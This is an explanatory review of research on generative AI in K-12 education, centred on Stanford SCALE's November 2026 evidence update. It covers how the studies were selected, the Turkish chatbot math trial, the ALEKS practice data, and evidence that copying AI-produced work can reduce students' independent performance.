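# Stanford SCALE's November 2026 review of the evidence on AI in K-12 education

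## What is the November 2026 review and why was it written?

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review* surveys research on how generative artificial intelligence affects students' learning and teachers' work. K-12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text, images or other content in response to what a user enters. The SCALE Initiative, an education research group at Stanford University, published the review on 10 November 2026. Seth Walker, Lily Fesler, JP Martinez Claeys, Chris Agnew and Susanna Loeb wrote the review, which adds 32 studies to the 20 in SCALE's first review, from March 2026.

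Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. AI often makes learning more enjoyable without increasing how much students learn. It can save teachers time on lesson planning and help them give more and better feedback, but in one trial in Turkey, students whose teachers received an AI assistant lost motivation and confidence. Most of the new studies took place in colleges and universities, and the authors warn against generalizing the findings to American schools as a whole.

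### Stanford's AI Hub and its collection of research

SCALE, which stands for Systems Change for Advancing Learning and Equity, is part of the Stanford Accelerator for Learning. Loeb, a professor of education, is its faculty director. Many well-supported teaching methods already exist, according to the Accelerator's *Our work*, and SCALE focuses on the harder job of getting large numbers of schools to use them.

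The AI Hub for Education is a SCALE project that began in January 2025, and Agnew is its managing director. Agnew told Moon in *Q&A*, an interview for the policy group FutureEd, that the hub was set up to find out which uses of AI help schools and which don't, and to consider how the technology might change long-standing school systems. The hub's readers are mainly superintendents, state officials and others who decide what schools buy and allow.

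The Hub's main resource is the Research Repository, a searchable collection of academic papers that the staff update every month. It includes descriptive studies, technical papers, experiments and reviews of other research, but not news articles. Most of the papers are preprints, which researchers make public before other experts have reviewed them for a journal. The staff select papers for their relevance to American schools, without judging their quality at that stage.

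In January 2023, only 28 papers met the collection's criteria, according to the March review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026). The count rose to 818 by October 2025 and 1,686 by the end of June 2026. Few of these papers would help a school judge whether a tool works. Of the 818, 46% described how people use AI or what they think of it, and another 46% reported technical work such as building a system or testing a model's accuracy. Only 8% were randomized trials.

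The Walton Family Foundation, the Overdeck Family Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the November review. Google's AI products are among the tools in the studies reviewed. All three funders also support the Hub and SCALE as a whole.

### What counts as causal evidence

Both reviews rest on studies that can show cause and effect. This restriction matters because simply comparing the grades of children who use AI more and less can be misleading. Education Week (2026) reported on a nationally representative survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among those who use AI, 55% of the children who find math hard use it weekly for schoolwork, compared with 46% of those who don't find math hard. Heavy users would probably have lower math grades than light users even if AI had no effect, because children who struggle turn to it more.

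A randomized trial removes this problem. Researchers assign students, classes or schools by chance to get a tool or go without it. The two groups then have similar proportions of strong students and keen teachers, so a later difference in scores can be attributed to the tool. The meaning of that difference depends heavily on what the other group does instead. A chatbot that beats a textbook may still do no better than a human tutor, and a trial that compares two versions of a chatbot doesn't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

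In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare users of a program with the most similar group of non-users they can find, without assigning anyone at random, and adjust for the differences they can measure. One example in the November review compares sixth graders whose schools used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing program, with sixth graders who had ordinary English lessons. Differences the researchers could not measure can still bias the results. For instance, schools that adopt a new program may have more energetic principals, and their students might have improved without it.

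Studies use different tests, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. The calculation is simple:

effect size = (average score with the tool − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose students without AI average 70 points on a test, students with AI average 72, and the standard deviation is 10 points. The effect is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 58% of it. Two of the larger trials in the November review, one in Taiwan and one in Sierra Leone, had effects of 0.15 and 0.258 SD, which would be 1.5 and 2.6 points on this test. Effects on different tests aren't always comparable, even in the same unit, because it is usually easier to raise scores on a quiz that researchers write about the lesson's exact material than on a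 state exam covering a year's work.

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large, usually less than one time in twenty. The more students a trial has, the smaller that difference can be. One trial in the November review had 20 participants. With ten in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between the groups would have to exceed about nine points to be significant. Another trial had 28,833 students. If they were split evenly, with the same standard deviation, a gap of about a quarter of a point would be enough. A finding of "no significant effect" in a small trial therefore often means that the trial was too small to detect a useful gain. In a very large trial, a significant gain may be too small to matter.

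### What the March review concluded

Fesler and colleagues found that 20 of the 818 papers met their standard for strong causal evidence. Fourteen were about AI tools for students and eight were about tools for teachers or tutors (two papers were in both groups). Half of the student studies took place in universities, three of them American, and the other half in high schools in Turkey, Britain, Germany, Belgium, Spain and Brazil, so none tested a student tool in an American K-12 school.

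Students usually did better work while they had access to AI, with gains in math practice, mathematical proofs, essay writing and a physics problem. In one exception, German university students who researched a scientific question with ChatGPT reasoned less well in their written recommendations than those who used a search engine.

Results were mixed on tests that students took without access to AI. In Brazil, a program that gave high school students automated comments on their essays raised their scores on a high-stakes writing exam. In an American university course on discrete mathematics, an AI tutor improved students' homework but made no significant difference to their exam results.

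The clearest case of the two measures giving opposite results is a randomized trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practiced math with a general-purpose chatbot, which was not built for teaching. A second group used a version that gave hints and withheld the answers, and a third practiced from a textbook. Students with the general-purpose chatbot did better than the textbook group during practice but scored 17% worse on an exam without AI.

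The most important distinction for reading the research is between doing a task well with AI and having learned something. A good essay or correct solution normally shows what a student can do. When a chatbot can write the essay, the result may reflect the abilities of both, and only a test without the chatbot can separate them. Even that test can mislead if it follows within minutes, because students forget, so a test days or weeks later is better evidence. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb draw the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* and note that most of the student studies up to then had measured results during AI use or shortly after it.

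Fesler and colleagues also saw more promise in tools with teaching guardrails than in general-purpose chatbots, but some of the evidence for this was weak. The Turkish students with the hint-giving version scored about the same on the exam as those with textbooks, so the guardrails prevented a loss but did not produce a gain. Two small studies of what students thought of "Socratic" chatbots, which answer a question with further questions, had conflicting results. Better support came from an experiment with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, where a chatbot that explained its reasoning step by step improved performance more than one that gave only the solution.

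The results for teachers were more positive. In a trial with 259 science teachers in England, those who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent about 25 minutes a week less preparing lessons, a reduction of 31%. Experts who rated the lesson materials without knowing who had used AI detected no loss of quality. In the United States, Tutor CoPilot suggested replies to human tutors during online math sessions. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among students of lower-rated tutors. Some of the other educator studies tested older software that does not generate text or other content, such as programs that analyze recordings of lessons, so the March conclusions about teachers were only partly about the kind of AI now in schools.

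On fairness between richer and poorer students, and on students' emotional and social development, Fesler and colleagues found almost no causal evidence.

### Why an update came before the full review

American students began using AI well before there was research to guide them. Barnard and colleagues report that 54% of middle and high school students in a 2025 survey by RAND, a research organization, said they used AI for school. In the same survey, 53% of English, math and science teachers said they used it in their teaching.

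Later figures are mostly higher. *More Students Use AI for Homework*, another RAND survey (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), found that 48% of students from middle school to college used AI for homework in May 2025, and 62% did in December. Younger students drove the increase, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk SLG (2026). The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025 and found that 54% used AI to help with schoolwork (Angelo, 2026, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*). The highest figure, four in five American students, comes from the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field (Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*).

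A spread from 54% to about 80% is too wide to be growth alone. The surveys cover different ages, some include college students, and "homework" in one question doesn't cover the same uses as "schoolwork" in another. We can safely say that more than half of American teenagers use AI for school, and that use is clearly rising. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same*, surveyed about 1,800 teenagers and 1,000 parents and found that use rose fast between 2025 and 2026. The increase was uneven. Parents with higher incomes used AI more and encouraged their children more to use it, which could open a gap in schoolwork between richer and poorer students.

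Among teachers, the big jump in AI use seems to have come in 2025. The share using AI was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, according to *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026). It may have leveled off since. *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* (Malek Ash) reports that the polling company Gallup found six in ten teachers using AI in the 2024–25 school year, and 32% using it at least weekly. In October 2026, Gallup's newest figure was 59% of K-12 educators, according to *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026). Of those users, 64% said AI had freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. That is their own impression, and measuring how much time they saved would require a trial with a comparison group.

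The tools were also changing. Several of the March studies tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its 2022 launch, while some of the newer trials use GPT-5. Barnard and colleagues point out that a tool may have changed considerably by the time a careful study of it appears.

SCALE plans its next comprehensive review for spring 2027, but Walker and colleagues say they didn't wait until then because AI is developing so quickly. They also had much more to report than in March. Of the 32 new studies, 28 concern tools for students. Five of those 28 took place in American K-12 settings, whereas the March review had no such studies. One of the four new studies of tools for educators also took place in an American K-12 setting. The update is narrower than a full review. Walker and colleagues considered only papers from October 2025 to June 2026 and checked whether each one supports a March conclusion,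 conflicts with one or opens a new topic.

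## How were the 52 papers chosen, and whom do they study?

The AI Hub added 868 papers to its Research Repository for October 2025 to June 2026, and Walker and colleagues accepted 32 of them. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, did part of the sorting, and Stanford researchers did the rest.

### From 868 papers to 32

Most papers enter the repository through an automated search of arXiv, an online archive of preprints. Fesler and colleagues explain that the search finds papers containing "education" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". A language model scores each paper from 1 to 10 for its relevance to AI in American K-12 schools, and a researcher confirms or changes the score. Papers that score 8 or higher go in, and a language model then tags them by type of study. Staff and users can also suggest papers.

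Of the 868 new papers, 201 were randomized trials or quasi-experiments. Walker and colleagues gave 185 of these to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model from Google, which scored each paper from 1 to 3 on eight aspects of its methods. A paper failed if it got a 1 on any aspect, and 81 passed. The researchers added 16 others that they had found while preparing the review and had not put through the AI check. That gave them 97 papers to read.

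The reviewers filled in a questionnaire for each paper and marked it "include", "exclude" or "needs additional review". Two more researchers read each paper marked for additional review and decided whether to include it. At least two people read every accepted paper. Walker and colleagues don't report how often reviewers disagreed, or how many of the 16 papers that had skipped the AI check were among the 32 accepted.

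| Stage | March review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers considered | 818 | 868 |
| Randomized trials and quasi-experiments | 103 | 201 |
| Passed the AI check of methods | 61 of 103 | 81 of 185 |
| Added without the AI check | no figure given | 16 |
| Accepted by researchers | 20 | 32 |

Studies that can show cause and effect are becoming more common. They made up 13% of the papers in March and 23% of those added since. The researchers were about equally strict both times, accepting roughly a third of the papers that reached them.

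The AI check, however, passed 59% of papers in March and only 44% in November. A footnote in the March review may explain part of the drop. Fesler and colleagues used the same eight aspects but ignored the scores on two, because the model kept marking papers down on them without good reason. In the November appendix, Walker and colleagues list all eight and mention no exceptions. If they counted all eight scores, the model may have rejected some sound studies. The newer studies may also have been weaker on average.

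### The federal standards behind the check

The model's instructions and the researchers' questionnaire both follow the handbook of the What Works Clearinghouse (2022), a program of the US Department of Education that reviews studies of teaching methods and products.

Four of the eight aspects concern the test, or whatever else the researchers use to measure success:

- **Validity.** The test has to measure what its name promises. A test of reading comprehension that only checks how fluently students read would fail.
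- **Reliability.** A student who took the test twice should get similar scores.
- **Alignment.** The test must not favor one group. A vocabulary test would do so if only the students with AI had seen the words on it.
- **Consistency.** Researchers have to collect results from both groups in the same way.

The other four concern the groups:

- **Confounding.** No outside factor may coincide exactly with use of the tool. If one school gets a chatbot and one other school doesn't, nobody can separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the school.
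- **Assignment.** Researchers can't override the random assignment in a trial, or drop students from the results because they hardly used the tool.
- **Change in the groups.** If many students leave a trial, and more leave one group than the other, the groups may no longer be comparable.
- **Similarity at the start.** In a quasi-experiment, the Clearinghouse accepts a starting gap of up to 0.05 SD. Researchers must adjust for a gap between 0.05 and 0.25 SD, and a larger one disqualifies the result. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those limits are half a point and 2.5 points.

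A well-run randomized trial can meet the Clearinghouse's standards "without reservations", but a quasi-experiment can meet them only "with reservations", because its groups may differ in ways the study didn't measure. Walker and colleagues use a single label, strong causal evidence, for both kinds of study.

Neither grade depends on the number of participants. The Clearinghouse considers sample size in a separate rating of how well a program works, which gives more weight to results from large samples at several sites. SCALE has no equivalent rating, so a trial with 20 people gets the same label as one with thousands. The Clearinghouse also considers whether a study's authors or the tool's developer wrote the test, but SCALE's eight aspects don't include this.

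### Supporting, conflicting and new evidence

Walker and colleagues then compared the new results with the March conclusions. They called evidence "supporting" if it agreed with a March conclusion and no study contradicted it. Evidence was "conflicting" if the effect went in the opposite direction, and "new" if the March review had not covered the topic. A much larger or smaller effect in the same direction did not count as conflicting.

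One clear conflict is over which educators gain most from AI. The March conclusion was that weaker educators do, largely because Tutor CoPilot had helped the students of lower-rated tutors most. In the new Turkish trial, exam scores fell among students of teachers who had performed below the median. The definitions are less helpful when a new study finds no significant effect where an older one found a gain, since the new study may just have been too small to detect a gain.

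The review describes results in words rather than pooling them into one average effect, as a meta-analysis would. This seems reasonable, since an average of math scores, essay quality and loneliness would mean very little. But readers don't get a sense of how large the effects usually are, and "mixed results" can describe a tiny trial with one result and a huge trial with the opposite result.

### The people in the studies

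Of the 52 papers, 42 are about tools for students and 12 are about tools for educators. Two papers are in both groups: the trial of automated essay comments in Brazil, and a British trial in which human tutors checked each message from an AI tutor before students saw it.

Twelve of the 32 new papers have K-12 participants, judging by the review's summary table. Ten of these papers test tools for students. The other two test tools for teachers, one with 874 teachers in the United States and one with 193 in Turkey. FutureEd reports that the Turkish teachers all worked for a chain of private schools, so their students may not be typical even of students in Turkey. The remaining 20 papers are about university students, university teaching assistants or, in one case, adults recruited through a website for study participants.

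In the first review in March, 13 of the 20 papers (65%) came from K-12 settings, compared with 38% of the new papers. No study of student tools includes anyone below grade 5.

Five of the new papers on student tools have participants in American K-12 education:

- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested an AI math tutor in Tennessee. Walker and colleagues give the sample as 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8, at 20 schools.
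- Heldreth and colleagues compared Learn Your Way, an interactive study program, with a digital textbook. They had 58 high school students.
- Schechter and colleagues wrote two papers on Coursemojo, the reading and writing program. One covers 2,045 sixth graders in Tennessee and the other 2,771 in Texas.
- Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online math program, with users from grade 5 to college. They compared problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot with problems that are not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

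Only the first two are randomized trials, and Heldreth and colleagues recruited their students through a company, not through schools. That leaves one randomized trial of a student AI tool in American K-12 schools. Students in that trial used the software once, for 50 minutes, and took a test a week later, according to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*.

Walker and colleagues count 15 of the 28 new student papers as American, but 17 are from the United States according to their own descriptions. The difference may come from how they treated studies that recruited participants online. Three of the others are from Germany and two are from Taiwan. Canada, Brazil, Spain, Turkey and Sierra Leone have one each, and the review gives no country for the remaining paper.

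Most of these studies are small. Leaving aside the ALEKS records, the median is 148 participants, and ten of the 28 papers have fewer than 100. Many studies consist of a single session. The longer ones include an eight-week math trial in Sierra Leone and a five-month programming course in Taiwan. The longest delay the review mentions before a test is 45 days, in a study of Brazilian business students, so this evidence can't show whether students still benefit a year later.

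The subjects covered also differ from those that matter most in K-12 schools. Papers measuring results in science and technology rose from 3 to 16, and at least seven of the new student papers involve writing or correcting computer code. Walker and colleagues suggest that the large number of university studies explains this. Papers on social and emotional outcomes rose from 3 to 11.

### Older software in the total of 52

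The two reviews define AI differently. In March, Fesler and colleagues included papers that used the term "AI" and studied any use of AI or machine learning, except tutoring programs that predate language models. The November review covers only generative AI. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the March review included other software, but they still add all 20 of its papers to the 32 new ones.

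They do not say how many of the 20 would fail the newer definition. From the descriptions, there appear to be five:

- two trials of software that analyzed recordings or transcripts of lessons and gave teachers feedback
- the Brazilian trial of automated essay comments
- a Korean trial of weekly progress reports for home tutors
- a 2018 trial in which teachers wore smart glasses that showed them which students were struggling

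A sixth, an automatic grader for mathematical proofs, is a borderline case. Without the five, the total is 47.

The change would remove only one or two of the 42 papers on students. It would affect the evidence on educators much more, because all five papers are in that group. Only seven of the 12 would remain to show what generative AI does for teachers, and two of those are about university teaching assistants.

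### Studies that the search may have missed

In October 2025, 87% of the papers in the repository came from arXiv. Computer scientists and physicists post most of their work there, but many education researchers don't. In the November review, Walker and colleagues cite the arXiv version of 14 of the 32 accepted papers, but they do so for only one of the 12 papers with K-12 participants, the ALEKS study. The other 11 appeared in journals, conference proceedings or other preprint archives, or as reports and working papers. Some of those 11 may also be on arXiv. Even so, the routine search seems to be weakest at finding studies with K-12 participants, which are the ones schools need most.

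Walker and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they also accept suggestions from researchers and teachers and prompt several language models for causal studies the search missed. These extra steps probably account for many of the K-12 papers, but they are hard for another team to repeat and may favor studies that have already had publicity.

The review does not include *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu. They followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and concluded that AI use had lowered exam scores, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026). The paper appeared in the Social Science Research Network's archive on 23 June 2026, a week before the cutoff. SCALE may have overlooked it, or may have judged that its comparison was not good enough. If it did qualify, it would be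 among the largest studies in the review.

The AI check could also have excluded good studies. Gemini rejected 104 papers, and Walker and colleagues accept that some of these may have deserved a reading. To limit such errors, they failed a paper only for the lowest possible score. They don't report the model's sensitivity, meaning the share of eligible papers that it correctly lets through.

Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, propose abandoning an AI screening tool if its estimated sensitivity, the share of eligible papers it accepts, is below 80%. At exactly 80%, the November review would be missing up to eight eligible papers, a quarter of the number accepted. At 95%, it would be missing about two. Researchers could estimate the number missing by reading a random sample of the 104 rejected papers.

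### Papers from after the cutoff

Walker and colleagues say they considered papers published up to 30 June 2026. Many clearly met that deadline. For example, a draft of the Taiwanese programming trial went online in March, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. But the review cites at least two papers in versions that appeared after 30 June.

One is *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Contractor and Reyes (2026). In July, they posted the version that the review cites, but a draft dated March 2026 is on the conference website of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization. The study therefore existed well before the deadline, so including it seems fair.

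The Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues is harder to fit within the stated dates. The NBER planned to release the paper on 17 August, seven weeks after the cutoff. The authors had given reporters a draft before then, so the Stanford team may have had one too. The paper could also be one of the 16 that the team added while preparing the review.

Using a late paper doesn't make its results less reliable, and the Tennessee trial is especially valuable as the only randomized trial of its kind. But the selection then depends partly on which late papers the team happened to know about. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the NBER paper numbered immediately before the Tennessee trial, reports a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the online learning organization Khan Academy. It is not among the 52, and Walker and colleagues don't explain whether they rejected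 it, missed it or considered it too late.

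## What happens to learning when AI does the student's work?

A student can ask a chatbot to explain fractions, or paste in the fractions homework and copy out the answers. Walker and colleagues call the copying "AI for producing work", a term that also covers having AI write an essay or a computer program. They conclude that using AI this way can make students perform worse when working alone later. The evidence comes from one strong trial in Turkey, a very large set of American math records and several small studies of university students.

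### Why easier practice can teach less

Teachers set homework problems because working them out helps students learn, not because they need the answers. A tool that does this work for a student can therefore improve the homework while keeping the student from learning from it.

Psychologists call a more precise version of this idea desirable difficulties. Some ways of studying feel slow and lead to more mistakes at the time, but students remember more weeks later. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* gives examples such as recalling a fact from memory, spreading practice over several days, and producing an answer instead of recognizing one. A student who gets finished answers from a chatbot skips most of that effort.

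Using a tool to save mental effort, known as cognitive offloading, isn't always harmful. A student who multiplies with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and judge whether the result makes sense. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) argues that copying a chatbot's whole solution is different because the student does none of the reasoning.

The theory predicts that students who merely copy AI-written answers will produce better work with AI but score lower without it. It also leaves room for AI-written answers to help, since a student who studies a good solution closely may learn a lot from it.

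### The trial in Turkey

The March review already included the best test of that prediction. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues held four 90-minute math sessions in about fifty classes, grades 9 to 11, at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted toward the students' grades.

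One group practiced with only textbooks and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot, and a third had the hint-giving tutor version instead. Both chatbots used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The researchers gave the tutor version the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

The researchers assigned whole classes to these groups. The school places students in classes at random, except for honors classes. The main analysis leaves those out, which left 839 students. The table shows scores out of 100, calculated by applying the estimated effects to the textbook group's average scores.

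| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chatbot scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than the textbook group, a loss of 17%, or about 0.2 SD, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 10 points. The simple comparison that the researchers had committed to before the trial gave a smaller gap of 3.5 points, or 11%. Other versions, with different adjustments or more students included, gave gaps between 4.1 and 6.9 points. The evidence for a loss is good, but the widely quoted 17% is one of several reasonable estimates.

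One possible reason for the loss is that the chatbot taught students wrong math. The researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51% of the time. If students had learned its wrong methods, their scores should have dropped most on the exam problems whose practice versions it got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this. The chatbot's arithmetic errors may have lowered exam scores somewhat, but that result was borderline.

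The other possibility is that students copied the answers without working through them, and the chat records support this. In 49% to 68% of opening messages to the plain chatbot, depending on the session, students either asked for the answer or just repeated the question. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also hurt students' performance during practice about as much as its wrong methods did. High school students can usually spot an arithmetic error if they read the solution, so many of them probably didn't read it.

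Students who had used the plain chatbot scored lower on the exams than the textbook group, but in surveys afterward they did not think they had learned less or done worse. Laptops alone can't explain the lower scores, because the tutor group used them too and scored about the same as the textbook group.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the trial in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial covered only one school, and students took each exam immediately after practicing. It also used GPT-4, which is long out of date. A current model would get far more of the practice problems right, which should raise practice scores further. But if students did worse on the exam because they had copied answers, more accurate answers would not prevent that.

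### American math practice after ChatGPT

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect outside an experiment, in ten years of practice records from ALEKS, which more than four million students use each year.

They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to hand over because the student has to read a figure and manipulate a graph on the screen. If students were using chatbots to get through their practice, word problems should have changed more than graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

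estimated effect = change for word problems − change for graph problems

The subtraction removes anything that affected both kinds of problem equally, such as the pandemic, phones or weaker preparation in earlier grades.

Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high school students spent on word problems fell 31% relative to graph problems. The drop was 27% for college students and 9% for middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. The older students went from about four minutes per word problem to less than three, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. The researchers believe that some students now spend only seconds on a problem, which pulls the average down.

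This comparison works only if the two kinds of problem would otherwise have changed in the same way, but before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. That earlier trend can't account for the later drop, and the true effect may be a little larger than the estimate.

Students might also have become faster because they had become better at word problems, but then they would have been faster whether or not they were supervised. ALEKS also runs college placement tests, which some students take under supervision and others don't. On unsupervised tests, the time spent on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests it did not change, with a margin of error of about 3% either way.

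The evidence that students learned less is much more limited. It comes from students entering college, who typically take a placement test, practice in ALEKS and then retake the test. Rismanchian and colleagues used only the questions that ALEKS chose at random, about one in 30, because it normally chooses questions according to how well the student is doing. On supervised retests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to the odds for a graph problem.

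A 25% fall in odds is smaller than it sounds. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one:

- A student who gets 80% right has odds of 80 ÷ 20, or 4.
- A 25% fall reduces the odds to 3.
- Three right answers for each wrong one is a score of 75%.

A student who would have scored 80% on these problems scores 75%. FutureEd instead reports a fall from about 80% to about 60%, and describes this as a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds. Those figures are inconsistent, because a fall from 80% to 60% takes the odds from 4 to 1.5, a reduction of more than 60%.

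Even the five-point loss is uncertain. The estimate comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, not from the 3.2 million practice records, and the odds of a correct answer could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. A student who would have scored 80% could therefore score anywhere from 69% to just under 80%.

On unsupervised retests, by contrast, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain both this rise and the fall under supervision. The rise is good evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but the fall could have a separate cause. If students' reading had worsened after 2022, for example, they would have done worse on supervised word problems but not on graph problems, and they could still have used chatbots to raise their unsupervised scores.

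Scores on the two kinds of problem moved together before ChatGPT, which counts against a long decline in reading. But the retest records begin only in the second half of 2020, so the period before ChatGPT is short and overlaps with the pandemic. The researchers also tried imaginary release dates to check that their method didn't find an effect where there was none. Two of these, in 2018 and 2019, are earlier than the first retest record, so they add little to the check.

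Walker and colleagues count this as a K-12 study, but its only finding about school students is that they spent less time on word problems. A conference abstract from April 2026, *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI*, adds some evidence on retention, using ALEKS data from middle school to college. On the tenth of problems where students had sped up most, the share they still remembered at later checks fell by more than 5%, while on the other problems it changed by less than 0.5%. The abstract combines all ages, so the decline among school students could be larger or smaller.

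None of these records contain direct evidence of AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also has five authors, four of whom work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The comparison will become less useful, too. Newer AI systems can read images and operate a web browser, so students can increasingly use AI for the graph problems as well.

### Four small studies

Barcaui measured what students remembered after a much longer delay. In November 2024, Brazilian business undergraduates studied artificial intelligence and machine learning, some with ChatGPT and some with traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the answers right and the other group 68.5%. The difference of 0.68 SD is more than three times the one in Turkey.

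Barcaui randomly assigned 120 students to two groups, but the reported statistics imply that only 85 took the test. With 29% of the students missing, the groups may no longer have been comparable, for instance if more motivated students were more likely to take the test in one group than in the other.

It is also unclear whether this trial belongs under AI for producing work. Walker and colleagues put it there and say AI helped the students finish a presentation faster, but Barcaui describes ChatGPT as a "study aid". If the students mainly used it to study, the trial is evidence against the reviewers' claim that studying with AI is the safer use.

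Two of the other studies are about programming. In one, *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave 24 Canadian undergraduates a coding task with either ChatGPT or ordinary online resources. Beginners with ChatGPT wrote better programs, but most had a weak grasp of why their solution worked. Beginners without it generally understood more. Intermediate students did about equally well either way, and they also understood more without ChatGPT. If the students were split evenly, there were only six in each combination of experience and tool, so one or two unusual students could change the result.

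Gardella and colleagues had 22 students at an American university write programs with either a human partner or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. About a week later, the students repeated the tasks alone. Walker and colleagues report that performance fell more in the Copilot group. But Copilot had raised that group's initial scores, so a bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean they learned less. With only 22 students, the retest could reveal only a very large difference. Everyone had help at first, so the study also can't show whether students would have learned more by working alone.

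The best-known of the four is the "cognitive debt" study by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to a summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connections between brain networks. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Weaker brain activity is to be expected if ChatGPT did much of the writing, and people may forget an essay they barely wrote without having become worse at writing.

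Kosmyna and colleagues also found that the ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. This finding matters more for learning, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that last session. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of its results. Walker and colleagues still cite the study beside the Turkish trial as a case of students performing worse on assessments without AI, though it is much weaker evidence of that than the Turkish exams are.

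### Did copying cause the loss?

A randomized trial can show the effect of giving students a chatbot, but not the effect of using it in a particular way unless the researchers also assign how students use it. In the Turkish trial, students chose whether to copy. Those who copied most may have been less interested in math, and might have done badly on the exam whichever group they were in. The same problem affects Contractor and Reyes's finding that students who mainly used AI to draft their essays lost their gains once they wrote without it.

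The tutor version in the Turkish trial is more informative because classes were randomly assigned to use it. But unlike the plain chatbot, it withheld answers and had correct solutions and teachers' advice to draw on. Either difference could have prevented the loss. Copying remains the more likely cause of the loss, since the plain chatbot's wrong methods had no clear effect on exam scores.

A lower score without AI may also reflect less effort on the test itself. In three experiments on math and reading, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*) found that people did better while they had AI help, but afterward gave up sooner and did worse on their own. The Turkish students took their exams directly after practice, so some of their loss could have come from giving up sooner on hard problems. This explanation is less convincing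 for Barcaui's test, which students took 45 days after using ChatGPT.

Studies that compare different amounts of AI help fit the copying explanation fairly well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compares people who used a chatbot with people who used a coding agent, which can write and edit whole programs. When asked to identify their own code, agent users scored 59% and chatbot users scored 96%. Among the chatbot users, those who asked for short snippets or help with design tended to understand their programs better than those who asked for the code itself. But they chose what to ask for, so the better programmers may have asked for less.

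Having AI write code doesn't always reduce learning. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), students alternated between working with and without ChatGPT on two assignments. With it, they understood functions less well but structures better. In an earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with an AI code generator did about as well as other beginners on later tests without it, including one a week afterward. Their training also included modifying code by hand, so they still got practice that the AI could not do for them.

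## Does AI help students who use it to study?

Students can ask a chatbot to explain a difficult page, give a hint or comment on a draft they wrote themselves. Walker and colleagues call this "AI for learning support". They conclude that it appears better for learning than having AI produce the work, but that "neither type of use consistently improves learning".

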